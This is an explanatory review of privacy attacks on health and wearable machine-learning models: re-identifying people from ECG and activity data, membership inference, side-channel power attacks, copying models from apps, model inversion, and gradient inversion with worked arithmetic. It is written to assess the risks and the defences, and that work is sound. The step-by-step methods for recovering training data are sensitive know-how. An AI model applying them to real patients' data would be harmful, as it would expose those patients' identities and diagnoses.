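Knolle and colleagues found that people with rare conditions face a higher risk from attacks on trained models. This may not hold when the attacker matches recordings directly. The Siamese network correctly judged whether two ECGs came from the same person 91.7% of the time overall and 96.0% when the ECGs were normal. Chikwetu and colleagues describe another study, of 40,000 patients with 12-lead ECGs, in which the identification rate was about 95% overall but only 79% for people with premature beats from the lower chambers of the heart.

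A likely reason is that a diseased heart changes more between recordings. A stable abnormality could still make someone easier to identify. In one small study in the same review, the easiest of six people to identify was the only one with heart disease, but this is too little evidence to draw a conclusion. Linkage is therefore a risk for healthy wearers too, and a maker can't prevent it just by withholding data from its rarest cases.

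### What the attacker already has

*Feasibility of Reidentifying Individuals in Large National Physical Activity Data Sets* (Na, Yang and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, 2018) is often cited for the finding that a computer could re-identify 95% of adults from activity data. The researchers considered a scenario in which an employer has its workers' step data from a wellness programme and receives "de-identified" health records that include similar data. They used data from a survey in which people wore a motion sensor on the hip, trained a model on the records from Monday to Wednesday, and tried to identify the same people from their records for Thursday and Friday of that week.

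The 95% figure is for activity combined with age, sex, education, income, ethnicity and country of birth. Those six facts alone identified 81% of the 4,720 adults in the 2003–2004 survey, while activity alone identified about 6%. The demographic facts left only a few candidates for most people, and the activity data helped to choose between them. With only activity, age and sex, the success rate fell to 32%. A company that publishes movement data could therefore reduce the risk considerably by removing the demographic details or making them less precise. Adding up movement over longer periods does less. With daily totals instead of 20-minute ones, activity and all six facts still identified 87% of adults.

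All these attacks require a reference recording from the target. *Navigating open data sharing and privacy in the age of clinical AI* calls results of this kind "pseudo-reidentification", and Chikwetu and colleagues also argue that matching two records without names doesn't identify anybody. The attacker needs a recording with a name on it. Employers, insurers, app developers and doctors may well have one, and wearers can export ECGs themselves. An attacker with a named ECG may already know about a heart condition, but a match could reveal everything else in the matched record. In an example from the review, an employer with wearable data finds an employee in a stroke study's shared dataset and learns that the employee has HIV.

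### Devices that send only labels or events

A device can avoid sharing a waveform by sending only its conclusion, such as "moving" or "not moving". *Sensor Privacy as a Spectrum* (Paul, Bovero and colleagues, 2026) measures what an outsider can still infer from that output. It treats privacy as a game that specifies what the attacker sees, what else the attacker knows, and which private fact the attacker must guess. The score is the attacker's performance minus that of a simple baseline such as random guessing. A device passes if no attacker of a given type beats the baseline by more than a chosen margin. Unlike differential privacy, this test guarantees nothing against better attackers.

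The framework separates two sources of leakage. Statistical leakage is limited by how much information the output can carry, which depends on the sensor, its place on the body and how coarsely the device summarises the signal. Algorithmic leakage is what an attacker gains by analysing patterns over time, combining several channels or using outside knowledge. For example, an attacker can't tell walking from jogging from one "moving" label, but might be able to from the rhythm at which the label switches on and off.

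Eleven volunteers wore sensors on both wrists and ankles and in a front pocket while they walked, jogged, climbed and descended stairs, sat, stood and lay down. A small decision tree on the sensor chip reduced the motion to a yes-or-no output that indicated shaking. When the researchers shuffled short windows of this output, an attacker identified the right activity about 30% to 35% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing at random among the seven activities. With the windows in their original order, accuracy rose to between 56% and 67%. An attacker who could also see the raw accelerometer and gyroscope data reached 97% to 99%.

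The accuracy of about 35% that Paul and colleagues describe as the ceiling for the shuffled output is better understood as what their attackers achieved than as a limit on all attackers. They call it a ceiling because the output carries only 0.7 to 0.8 bits of information about the activity, and a perfect answer needs 2.81. But Fano's inequality, which they cite, would allow an accuracy of about 58% with 0.7 to 0.8 bits if the seven activities were equally common. A limit for shuffled windows also does not apply to a sequence, which can carry much more information.

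The attack on the yes-or-no output doesn't need a reference recording from the victim. When the researchers trained it on other people's data from two public datasets, with phones at the waist or in a pocket, it identified the activity 49% to 63% of the time. It worked almost as well when they trained it on data from one part of the body and tested it on data from another. Attacks on the raw signals were more accurate, but their accuracy fell from 98% to 78% when the sensor position changed. The yes-or-no output gave much better protection for varied movements. Among 21 hand and arm gestures, accuracy was 26% from the yes-or-no output and 86% from the raw data.

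These experiments reveal people's activities, but not their names or illnesses. The label that a health device outputs may be a diagnosis, however, and a series of dated labels also gives a history. *Challenges of identification and anonymity in time-continuous data from medical environments* suggests that a sequence of unusual events in an ECG could also serve as a patient's signature, which an attacker could compare with other records by counting the differences. According to the paper, nobody has yet shown this to be feasible.

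### Devices that send embeddings

An embedding can carry far more information than a yes-or-no output. *When Certificates Fail* (2026) trained an encoder on EEG for a task other than identifying people, then tested whether a simple classifier could tell from the embeddings which of 15 people a recording came from. The classifier was right 48% of the time on a held-out session, compared with 6.7% for guessing.

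Paul and colleagues tried to use embeddings to link people across two movement datasets, but failed because the embeddings grouped by dataset instead of by person. This is weak evidence of safety, because the datasets came from different devices and sensor positions. The paper also doesn't identify anyone who took part in both, so there may have been no correct match to find. They consider the risk higher when the devices and positions match.

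*Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking* (2026) examined three large EEG encoders that developers can reuse for many tasks. An attacker who had reference recordings from a person could link that person to embeddings, but could not do this for people without reference recordings. This linking worked much better than membership inference on the same embeddings.

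## Experiments that detect whose data trained a model

Membership inference doesn't require a dataset to search, as a linkage attack does. An attacker needs only a named recording and access to a model, so contributors are at risk even if the model's maker never publishes or loses their data. Some experiments give the attacker the predictions that any customer can see, while others provide embeddings, training updates or measurements of the electric current that a chip draws.

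### Predictions

Knolle and colleagues tested seven datasets: two of chest X-rays and one each of mammograms, skin photographs, eye scans, emergency-department records and ECGs. The ECG dataset has 21,799 ten-second recordings from about 18,900 patients. For each dataset, they trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients, so about 100 models had trained on any one recording and about 100 had not. They calculated an attack AUC for each recording by comparing the confidence of the two groups of models on it, and then scored each patient by the highest AUC among that patient's recordings.

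In early tests, the researchers divided the data by recording instead of by patient, so a model that lacked one of a patient's recordings had often trained on a similar one. This narrowed the gap in confidence and made patients with several similar recordings look safer than they were. The same mistake could have a larger effect in an audit of watch data, because each wearer may contribute thousands of similar recordings.

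The researchers took standard steps against overfitting, in which a model fits its training data so closely that it does worse on new data. The ECG model had a diagnostic AUC of 0.916 on new patients. It had about 1.5 million parameters, or roughly 1.5 megabytes at one byte each, so a similar model could plausibly run on a phone or watch.

Every dataset had a small group of highly exposed patients, even though pooled results were close to guessing. Pooled results at a false-positive rate of one in 10,000, the usual way to find a few exposed people, didn't adequately reveal this group either. The highest scores can't be explained by luck. With 100 models trained on a recording and 100 trained without it, a recording that had no effect on training would usually score between 0.42 and 0.58, far below the 0.95 that the researchers count as near-perfect.

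These scores are for a well-equipped attacker who can estimate precisely how much one recording changes a model. The researchers also tried a less demanding attack on two public chest X-ray models. It used one other public model for comparison, required no training and could run on a computer without a graphics processor. The attack AUCs were 0.61 and 0.65. However, the members came from one hospital and the non-members from another, so the AUCs may partly reflect differences between the hospitals.

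In the test most relevant to watches, the attacker has only lead I. The researchers simulated this by setting the other eleven leads to zero before querying the model. Attacks were generally less successful, but some patients still had high scores. The lead came from the same recording that had trained the model, whereas a watch would capture different heartbeats on a different day, so an attacker with a watch recording would face a harder task. The test is closer to a case where a wearer's own watch recordings trained the model and an attacker later obtains the wearer's exported ECG file.

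An attacker may not need a recording if the model uses ordinary clinical facts. In the emergency-department data, some patients remained highly exposed to an attacker who had only basic information such as age, sex, main complaints and vital signs.

Larger models exposed more people. On skin photographs, the smallest model had no images with an attack AUC of 0.95 or more. The share was one in 10,000 for a larger network of the same design, one in 1,000 for a transformer, and one in ten for a transformer that took in more detailed images. Diagnostic performance also improved greatly, so developers would have had to trade privacy for accuracy. On chest X-rays there was no such trade-off, because the transformers exposed more patients than the smaller networks and also diagnosed less well. The one-in-ten figure may not carry over to sensor data. The skin dataset had only 16,523 images and no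 patient identifiers, so the researchers had to treat every image as a different patient.

### Which patients are most exposed

To find out who faced the greatest risk, Knolle and colleagues compared the make-up of the 1% of recordings with the highest attack AUC in a dataset with that of the whole dataset. In the emergency-department data, patients with Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes) were more than twice as common in this top 1% as in the whole dataset. Black patients were 31% more common and cancer patients 18% more common.

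The differences were much larger in mammography. Images with findings suspicious of cancer appeared nearly 13 times as often as expected, and images of extremely dense breasts more than eight times as often. The model was trained only to estimate breast density, and its training labels did not include tumours. A recording can therefore be exposed because of a feature that the developers never trained the model to detect.

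Group size explains part of the pattern. Most of the large excesses were in groups that supplied less than 20% of a dataset's records, but the correlation between size and excess was only weak to moderate. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026), a later study of chest X-ray models, cites research in which memorisation by other medical models depended on how rare and distinctive a sample was. That would fit the mammography result. It would also mean that a watch maker could compare exposure by age, sex and race and still miss the most exposed wearers, such as people with an unusual heart rhythm.

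Being in the top 1% is relative, so not everyone in that group necessarily faces a near-perfect attack. Some comparisons also mix several causes. For example, differences between racial groups in the mammography data probably reflect differences in breast density.

The researchers fear a vicious circle in which people from small groups trust medical AI less, contribute less data, and then receive less accurate diagnoses. They did not ask any patients about trust, so this is a conjecture.

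The researchers tried differential privacy on the ECG and mammography models. Exposure fell as ε decreased, and patients' scores exceeded the per-recording limit only at ε = 1.

Some of the patients who exceeded the limit may have done so by chance. If the noise follows a bell curve, ε = 1 caps the attack AUC at about 0.58 for a dataset the size of the ECG dataset. With 100 models on each side, a recording that had no effect on training would still score above 0.58 about 2% of the time, and using each patient's highest score makes this more likely. The case for protecting whole patients follows from the mathematics and doesn't depend on these results.

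### Scores and embeddings

Many developers reuse a general-purpose encoder instead of training a model from scratch. An encoder doesn't output a diagnosis, so an attacker can't use its confidence in the correct diagnosis to infer whose data trained it. *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders* (Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether other outputs reveal membership in the training data. Some of the same researchers also worked on the linkage attack on public ECGs.

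The experiments used four types of encoder, trained separately on each of five public datasets. Two are contrastive, meaning they learn to give similar embeddings to two altered copies of the same ten-second stretch of ECG and different embeddings to other stretches. The other two learn to fill in hidden parts of the signal.

In the first attack, the attacker sees only a score for each stretch of data. For a contrastive encoder, the score is the similarity between the embeddings of two altered copies of the stretch. For an encoder that fills in gaps, the score is its error, which a real device might report as a measure of signal quality. The attacker collects scores from up to 2,000 stretches per person. A small neural network, trained on people whose membership the attacker already knows, then uses the average, spread and highest scores to classify each person as in or out of the encoder's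 training data.

In the second attack, the attacker sees the embeddings themselves, averages them for each person, and measures the distance from that average to the five nearest known members. The table shows the results for SimCLR, one of the contrastive encoders. The published detection rates imply the number of members in each embedding test. For BUTQDB, for example, the rates are all multiples of one-seventh.

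| Dataset | People in dataset | Members in embedding test | Attack AUC from scores | Attack AUC from embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUTQDB (wearable recordings) | 15 | 7 | 0.931 | 1.000 |
| CHFDB (heart failure) | 15 | 7 | 0.620 | 1.000 |
| LTDB (day-long recordings) | 7 | 3 | 0.594 | 0.750 |
| MITDB (arrhythmia) | 47 | 23 | 0.585 | 0.680 |
| SHAREE (high blood pressure) | 139 | 69 | 0.647 | 0.690 |

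A perfect score on seven people is weak evidence. Even if an attack correctly classifies all seven members and all seven non-members, its true detection rate could be as low as 59% and its false-positive rate as high as 41%, based on 95% confidence intervals. The lower scores on the larger datasets may mean that each person has less influence on an encoder trained on more people, as Wang and colleagues suggest, but small tests are also more likely to produce extreme results.

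A more serious problem is that all the non-members came from other datasets. The researchers chose this design because a developer often trains on everyone in a dataset, which leaves nobody from it to serve as a non-member. As a result, members and non-members differed in many ways besides membership. Everyone in CHFDB, for example, had heart failure. The BUTQDB recordings came from a wearable sensor that took 1,000 samples a second, while the other datasets used 128 to 360. The researchers converted everything to 250 samples a second, but the conversion can leave traces.

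The embedding attack measures how closely a person's recordings resemble those of known members, who all come from the same dataset. An encoder that had never trained on that dataset might separate members from non-members just as well, but the paper doesn't report repeating the attack with one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that equipment, noise and resampling may explain part of their results. They argue that learning which institution a recording came from is a privacy risk in itself. That may be true, but an attacker doesn't need the encoder to learn this if features of the recording itself reveal it.

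The SHAREE result has the same weakness, although the larger test makes it more stable. With the threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, the embedding attack identified 26% of members. This would be a substantial leak if the attack was detecting membership rather than which dataset the data came from.

Withholding embeddings would not reliably have stopped the attacks. For one of the encoders that fill in gaps, the attack AUC on BUTQDB was 0.944 using error scores alone, compared with 0.750 using embeddings. A simple threshold on the error scores achieved the higher AUC and did better than the trained neural network.

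In *Membership Inference Against Self-supervised IMU Sensing Applications* (2025), Zhao, Wang and Wang studied encoders for motion data and made a better comparison by taking non-members from the same datasets as members. Their attack makes 100 altered copies of a short recording and measures how much the embedding changes. If the person was moving, it flattens a small part of the signal. If the person was still, it multiplies the accelerometer readings by 10 to 40. Such changes tend to scatter the embeddings of members' recordings more widely than those of non-members, probably because an encoder that has memorised a recording still responds to some altered copies as if they were the original.

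At a 1% false-positive rate, an attacker with similar data of their own identified 2% to 10% of members' recordings, and an attacker without such data identified 0.6% to 9%. These results are much weaker than the perfect scores for ECG encoders, and the better choice of non-members may be one reason.

In the strongest cases, about 90% of the recordings the attack flagged came from members, but half of all the test recordings came from members. If only one in 100 recordings came from a member, only about 8% of the recordings the same attack flagged would come from members.

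The three datasets again had few participants (nine, 24 and 30), of whom two, three and nine respectively were non-members. With only two non-members, one person's unusual way of walking could account for much of the difference between the groups. However, Zhao and colleagues judged each recording separately, and an attacker who combined many recordings from one person might do better.

Unlike Knolle and colleagues, they found no clear link between a model's size and how much it leaked. A simple three-layer network sometimes leaked more than networks with 18 or 34 layers, perhaps because it memorised its training data faster and all the networks trained for the same number of rounds. Using a small model on a watch therefore doesn't guarantee privacy.

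The researchers also adapted the encoders to new recordings from two people carrying four models of phone. The attack on the original contributors still worked, sometimes better than before. A watch that adapts its model to its wearer could therefore still expose the people whose data trained the original version. Stopping training early did not reliably weaken the attack either.

### Model updates

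In federated learning, the server can receive a model that one person's device has just trained on that person's data. *Private Data Leakage in Federated Human Activity Recognition for Wearable Healthcare Devices* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined what a server that inspects this model could learn from it. The study used five public datasets of human movement, with 8 to 36 people in each, and reported an accuracy of up to 92%. The review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues lists this as an example of membership inference.

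The server in this experiment inferred whose movements a recording showed, not whether the recording had trained the model. It already had labelled recordings from the target wearer and from one or two other people. It ran these through the model that the target's device had uploaded, and trained a classifier to recognise the target's recordings from the pattern of the model's confidence. It then used the classifier to sort unlabelled recordings from the same two or three people, which the device may or may not have used for training.

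Half of the recordings in each test came from the target, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. After several rounds of training, accuracy ranged from 66% to 92%, depending on the dataset, the model and the defences. These figures are weak evidence of how accurately a server could pick one wearer out of thousands.

The experiment is still useful because it shows that a model can reveal something about its wearer without overfitting. For example, one of the combined models was 94.5% accurate on training data from older adults and 94.6% on new data. The attack worked because each uploaded model fitted its own wearer's way of moving better than anyone else's.

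Ordinary measures against overfitting had mixed effects on the attack's accuracy. Tsiatsikas and colleagues write that these measures reduced it by 10% to 20%. In Chen and colleagues' final results, adding two such measures reduced it from 92% to 76% on one dataset but increased it from 83% to 92% on another.

The server had slightly more power than an honest-but-curious one, which follows the agreed procedure but inspects everything it receives. This server made sure the target took part in the first round, when the uploaded model reflected that wearer's data most strongly. It also needed access to each wearer's model separately.

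### Power use

A maker can hide a model's scores, embeddings and even its labels, but the chip still has to calculate them, and its power use gives away information. This kind of physical leak is called a side channel. Sanjaya and Mishra (2026), in *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning*, used power measurements to detect training-set membership on two simple microcontrollers, one 32-bit and one 8-bit.

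The attacker first trains four stand-in models on similar data and runs them on a chip identical to the target's. A probe records the chip's power use while each model processes examples that were and were not in its training data. The attacker uses these recordings to train a classifier to recognize patterns of power use that indicate an example was in the training data. The attacker then feeds a new example to the target device, records its power use and applies the classifier. Power use is most revealing near the end of the calculation, when the chip compares the scores for the possible answers and picks the highest.

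The best attack AUC was 0.907, close to the 0.945 of an attacker who could see the model's full output probabilities. The model was an image classifier that was 94% accurate on its training data but only 19% accurate on new images, where guessing among the ten categories would be 10% accurate. No maker would knowingly sell a health device with a model this inaccurate. Much of the attack consisted of detecting whether the model had classified an image correctly. When Sanjaya and Mishra used only correctly classified images, the AUC fell to 0.685.

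Models that worked well on new data leaked much less. The attack AUC was about 0.57 for a handwriting model that was 95% accurate on new digits.

All the tests used images, so it is unknown how well the attack would work on heart or movement signals. The attacker needs physical access to the device, knowledge of the model's design, the correct label for the example, and a way to feed that example to the device. On a skin patch, feeding in the example would mean replacing the sensor's live signal with a stored recording. The attack is therefore more plausible for someone who buys a used device and takes it to a laboratory than for a remote hacker. It threatens the people whose data trained the model, who may never have owned that device.

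Attackers may not always need a probe to measure energy use. Sanjaya and Mishra describe an earlier attack in which an ordinary Android app did this through the phone's own software, but the attacker first had to plant examples in the training data.

### Copying the model file

Someone who has the device may be able to copy the model from its storage without measuring power use. Often the device isn't needed either, because developers include the model in an app that anyone can download. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe a study that examined more than 200,000 Android apps and extracted 16,500 models. In another study, a tool reused the models from 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps, despite protections such as encryption and licence checks.

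A copied file removes most of the limits that a maker places on an attacker:

- The attacker can query the model as often as they like without the maker noticing.
- If the app displays only "atrial fibrillation", the attacker can still read the probability behind it, which the stronger attacks on predictions require.
- The attacker can also read the embeddings that the model calculates along the way.

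With some further work, the attacker may recover the gradients, which show how the model's error would change if each parameter changed slightly. App developers usually compile models into a form that can't calculate gradients, but researchers converted 92.6% of 244 compiled models back into a form that can. Using the converted models raised the success rate of a different type of attack, which alters an input to make the model give a wrong answer, from 10% to 89%.

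Knolle and colleagues left out attackers who have the model's parameters. They accept that such attackers pose a larger threat, but consider them unrealistic where developers deploy a model carefully. That assumption may be reasonable for a model on a hospital's server but looks optimistic for one inside a phone app.

The figures for Android apps don't show how easily someone could copy a model from a watch or a bedside monitor. In the study of 200,000 apps, methods that read models from memory or through side channels worked in the laboratory but often failed on real apps. The review also doesn't report how much a copied model file improves membership inference on health models.

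### When membership is harmful

Learning that someone's data trained a model can reveal their diagnosis if the model was trained only on people with one disease. Knolle and colleagues give the example of a model that uses routine blood tests to predict whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. "The more specific the training cohort is, the larger the privacy risk," Knolle says in Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*. If a watch maker trains a model on a broad sample of its customers, membership reveals little more than that a person owned the watch and shared data.

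The harm also depends on what the attacker already knows. If the attacker has a named person's ECG and it shows atrial fibrillation, learning that the person was in an atrial fibrillation study adds little, but learning that they were in a depression study would reveal something new.

*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025), which examines models trained on health records, argues that detecting a person's records in the training data does not by itself show a privacy risk, especially if the data had no names. It recommends checking which details an attacker must know for the attack to succeed. The risk is significant if those details fit only one person, and greater if the attacker needs to know very little. By this standard, there is particular concern for the emergency-department patients whom an attacker could detect from basic clinical facts, and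 for people who contribute ECGs, since the recording can often identify them.

Knolle and colleagues mostly used broad hospital datasets, so membership would often reveal little more than a visit to a particular hospital. Their audit doesn't directly show whether members of narrower groups are easier to detect. They may be, because each person has more influence on a model trained on fewer people. In Sanjaya and Mishra's handwriting tests, an attacker who could see the model's output probabilities achieved an AUC of 0.90 when the model had trained on 200 images and 0.57 when it had trained on 5,000.

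If a watch maker tried to improve its results for bigeminy by adapting a model using only recordings from people who have it, anyone who detected that a person's recordings were in the training data would also learn that person's diagnosis. Adding recordings from people with other rhythms would make being in the training data less revealing, but the model might still memorise recordings of rare rhythms.

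## Experiments that reconstruct data from models and training updates

In a reconstruction attack, the attacker tries to recreate a recording they don't have, or infer a hidden fact about the person, from a model, an embedding or a training update, whereas in a membership attack they already have the recording. Not all reconstruction attacks recover training data. Some recover only what a user has just sent to the model, and others work equally well on people who never contributed any data.

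### What a drug dose reveals about a patient's genes

Model inversion was first demonstrated on models that predict doses of warfarin, a blood thinner that many people with atrial fibrillation take to prevent strokes. The right dose depends partly on the patient's genes, so some dosing models use genetic markers along with details such as age. *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014) showed that an attacker with such a model and some demographic information about a patient could predict the patient's genetic markers.

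*Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice* (2019) describes the general method. The attacker knows all the patient information the model needs except one sensitive fact, knows how common each possible value of that fact is, and sees the model's output. The attacker then works out which value best explains the output.

For example, suppose a model outputs a dose of 35 milligrams a week for a patient without a certain genetic variant and 21 milligrams for the same patient with it, and 40% of people carry the variant. The attacker learns that the patient takes 21 milligrams a week. If real doses vary around the model's outputs with a standard deviation of 7 milligrams, that dose is about 7.4 times as likely for a carrier as for a non-carrier, so the probability that the patient carries the variant rises from 40% to 83%.

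This calculation doesn't require the patient's record to have been in the training data. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022) used two large datasets to compare such attacks with imputation, which fills in a missing value using only knowledge of the population. Most of the attacks were imputation, with the model supplying that knowledge, and the risk was the same whether or not a person's record was in the training data. A printed table of typical doses for each genetic variant would help the warfarin attacker in much the same way as the model does.

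The objection shows that the training data did not leak, but the patient may still be harmed. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* itself cites the computer scientist Graham Cormode's view that a model creates a privacy risk whenever it allows a more accurate inference about someone, whether or not that person's data trained it. A patient can prevent this inference by keeping the dose secret, but not by refusing to contribute data.

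Fredrikson and colleagues found that differential privacy could stop the attack, but only at a strength that made the risk of harm from wrong doses too high. This is expected in theory, because the link between gene and dose appears in many patients' records, and noise strong enough to hide it from an attacker also hides it from the doctor.

### Rebuilding an ECG from its embedding

An embedding can reveal far more about a recording than a dose reveals about a patient. *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?* (2026) describes a common way to reverse one. The attacker sends signals of their own to the encoder M, collects the embeddings, and trains a second model, a decoder A, to turn each embedding back into its signal. Training adjusts A to make the following quantity as small as possible:

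R(x, A(M(x)))

Here x is the original signal, M(x) is its embedding, and R measures how much the decoder's reconstruction differs from x. The attacker can then apply the decoder to a stranger's embedding.

*Inversion from ECG Foundation Model* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, Korea University, 2026) reconstructs ECGs from their embeddings. The target is an encoder that runs as a cloud service, receiving an ECG and returning an embedding that other software uses for tasks such as diagnosis. The attacker can query the service only a limited number of times, which would normally give too few examples to train a good decoder for turning embeddings back into ECGs. The attacker therefore first trains a model to imitate the encoder, then uses the imitation to produce as many extra training examples as the decoder needs.

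The researchers tested four ECG encoders. They trained the attack on one public dataset and tested it on another, so the attacker didn't need recordings from the victims' own dataset. They measured the error and correlation between the rebuilt and original waveforms, and compared the timing intervals within the heartbeat. They also ran the same disease classifiers on both versions to see how much medical information had survived.

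With 1,000 queries to one encoder, the classifiers' diagnostic AUC on rebuilt ECGs was 99.6% of their AUC on the originals, the study's highest figure. For example, if the AUC was 0.900 on the originals, it would be about 0.896 on the rebuilt versions. The percentage doesn't measure waveform accuracy or the share of patients on whom the attack succeeded. It also makes poor reconstructions look better than they are, because in the same example a useless reconstruction with an AUC of 0.5 would still score 56%.

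An attacker could often get a diagnosis from the embedding, since developers design these encoders for diagnosis. But this requires a classifier for that encoder's embeddings, whereas any ECG software or cardiologist can read a rebuilt waveform. If the waveform also keeps the distinctive shape of the person's heartbeat, the attacker could try to match it to a named recording.

Lee and colleagues' attack threatens people who use the service, who may never have contributed to its training. Training the encoder with differential privacy would not protect them, because the embedding is supposed to describe their recording. Wang and colleagues' membership attack used the same kind of encoder but threatened the people whose data trained it. Keeping embeddings on the device would stop Lee and colleagues' attack, but the encoder could still contain traces of its contributors' data. Both risks could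 extend to watches, since Wang and colleagues note that developers have built similar encoders for pulse signals and that companies already use encoders for wearable data.

### How a training update can contain the exact recording

Gradient inversion recovers training data from the updates that devices send to the server in federated learning. In the simplest form of federated learning, each update is the gradient of the model's error on the device's own data. For some models, the server can calculate the data from the gradient with a single division.

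Consider a model that makes a prediction from two numbers, such as a wearer's heart rate and movement relative to their averages. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds a constant called the bias:

prediction = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

Suppose the inputs are (0.8, −0.3), both weights are 1 and the bias is 0.2. The prediction is 0.7. If the correct answer is 0.2, the error is 0.5. When training minimises half the squared error, the gradient for the bias equals the error, and the gradient for each weight equals the error times that weight's input. The device therefore sends 0.5 for the bias and (0.40, −0.15) for the weights. The server divides the second by the first:

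(0.40, −0.15) / 0.5 = (0.8, −0.3)

It now has the wearer's exact data. It can also run the model on these inputs, get 0.7, and subtract the error of 0.5 to recover the correct answer, 0.2. In a health model, that answer might be a diagnosis.

The same division works on any fully connected layer, in which every neuron (a unit that calculates one such sum) receives every input. The neuron used must have been active and have a nonzero bias gradient. The server gets the sensor data if the layer is the first in the network, and otherwise gets only the intermediate numbers that reached that layer.

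Devices usually average the gradients from a batch of recordings. Suppose the batch also contains a second recording, (0.2, 0.6), with an error of 0.25. Its gradients are 0.25 for the bias and (0.05, 0.15) for the weights. The averages across both recordings are 0.375 for the bias and (0.225, 0) for the weights. Dividing the weight averages by the bias average gives (0.6, 0), which matches neither recording.

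In the general formula from *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the division returns a weighted sum of the recordings. Each recording's weight is its bias gradient divided by the sum of the bias gradients for the batch. In the example, the first recording has a weight of two-thirds because the model's error on it was twice as large as on the second.

A batch therefore gives the least protection to a recording that the model gets badly wrong. If one recording has an error of 0.5 and nine others have errors of 0.01 each, the first makes up 85% of the mixture. The wearer whose unusual rhythm would most improve the model may also have the recording that stands out most clearly in the update.

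Most networks are too complex for this division to return the recording, so the attacker has to search for it. The attacker guesses a recording x′ and a label y′, calculates the gradient they would produce, and compares it with the real one. The attacker then adjusts the guess to reduce the difference, and repeats this thousands of times:

choose x′ and y′ to minimise D(∇L(x′, y′), ∇L(x, y))

Here ∇L is the gradient of the model's error, x and y are the real recording and label, and D measures the distance between the two gradients. The attacker doesn't need to know x or y, because the device has already sent the gradient computed from them. The attack works well only if few other recordings would produce nearly the same gradient.

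### Recovering what the wearer was doing

Labels are easier to recover than recordings. Bock, Hopp and colleagues (2025) tested this on two datasets of motion signals in *Label Leakage in Federated Inertial-based Human Activity Recognition*. In the WEAR dataset, 18 people with sensors on their limbs performed 18 outdoor sports activities. In the Wetlab dataset, 22 people with a sensor on one wrist extracted DNA from onions and tomatoes.

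The most successful attacks read the bias gradient for each activity in the model's last layer. With the usual training method, this gradient equals the average probability the model gave to the activity minus the activity's share of the batch. If the model gave jogging an average probability of 0.2, but 70% of the batch was jogging, the gradient is −0.5. A negative value means that the activity occurred in the batch. To work out how often it occurred, the server has to estimate the model's average probability, which it doesn't see.

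Each batch contained 100 one-second stretches of movement. The table shows the average accuracy of the attacks that used bias gradients, with every activity weighted equally. An attacker who always guessed the same activity would score about 5% on WEAR.

| How the device fills a batch | WEAR, untrained model | WEAR, trained model | Wetlab, untrained model | Wetlab, trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
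| In the order recorded | 98.5% | 77.5% | 79.0% | 66.8% |
| Equal numbers of each activity | 48.9% | 54.2% | 52.2% | 44.5% |
| At random | 32.8% | 15.5% | 28.2% | 27.9% |

The order matters because each stretch overlaps the next by half, so 100 consecutive stretches cover only about 50 seconds. The wearer usually does only one activity in that time, so the server has only one label to find. Bock and colleagues warn that fitness trackers and health monitors are especially exposed if they send an update after each short session.

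The paper's text gives higher accuracies for random batches than its table does. With trained models, the text reports about 55% on WEAR and 50% on Wetlab for two of the three bias attacks, which is impossible if the table's averages for all three, 15.5% and 27.9%, are correct. The text's figures better fit the batches with equal numbers of each activity. The finding that batches in recorded order leak the most does not depend on the text's figures.

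Bock and colleagues recommend that a device wait until it has recorded a variety of activities and then shuffle them. They also suggest removing the bias terms from the model, but didn't test this. Splitting a batch into several training steps made little difference to most of the bias attacks on untrained models. Limiting the gradients and adding noise to them reduced the leak but didn't eliminate it.

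If the model detects heart rhythms, the labels are diagnoses. A wearer with persistent atrial fibrillation could fill a whole batch with one label, much as a jogger does. Developers often give rare conditions extra weight during training so that the model learns to detect them. Bock and colleagues expect this to make rare labels easier to recover. If so, a common way to improve results for people with rare conditions would also put their privacy at greater risk.

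### Recovering the signal itself

In *TS-Inverse*, Meijer, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to recover whole sequences of readings from models that forecast a time series. They used three datasets of electricity use and one of air quality, but no health data. An attacker would face a similar problem with a glucose monitor that learns to predict tomorrow's readings from today's, because in both cases the attacker has to recover the model's input readings and the later ones it was learning to predict.

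The researchers measured the average difference between the real and reconstructed values as a fraction of their average size. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is perfect, 0.1 means the values differ by about 10%, and 2 is the worst possible.

When each update came from a single sequence, the attack recovered that sequence almost perfectly from a simple fully connected network, with errors below 0.00001 on all four datasets. Older attacks were also very accurate on this network, so the low errors are due more to the type of model than to the new method. Errors were below 0.02 for a small convolutional network, which slides short filters along the signal, and ranged from 0.10 to 0.51 for a more complex convolutional network that detects longer patterns.

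Larger batches made the attack harder. On one electricity dataset, the error for the elaborate network rose from 0.08 with one sequence per batch to 0.47 with two and 0.55 with four. On another, it rose from 0.21 to 0.28 and then 0.78. But the attacker could regain some accuracy by assuming that the readings followed a daily cycle and a steady trend, and by learning their likely range from similar data. This reduced the error for four sequences on the first dataset to 0.12.

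That last figure is optimistic for the attacker. It comes from the best of several settings, each of which the researchers ran only twice. A real attacker wouldn't have the true readings needed to pick the best setting. The simulated attacker also had data from the same dataset as the victims. But a regular heartbeat repeats much more predictably than a household's electricity use, so the same approach might work better on an ECG, though electricity data can't settle that.

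Recurrent networks, which process a signal step by step and discard some information, were harder to attack. Meijer and colleagues recovered the general trend from a fully recurrent model, but not the detail. Many motion models contain recurrent layers. One of the two models that Bock and colleagues tested had them, and the server still recovered the labels.

### Why modern image models resist

The strongest evidence that gradient inversion is less dangerous than it first appeared comes from experiments on images. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025, since revised), Valadi, Beerens and colleagues tested modern models against an honest-but-curious server. They favoured the attacker by using one image per update, providing the correct labels and choosing a target because it was easy to attack.

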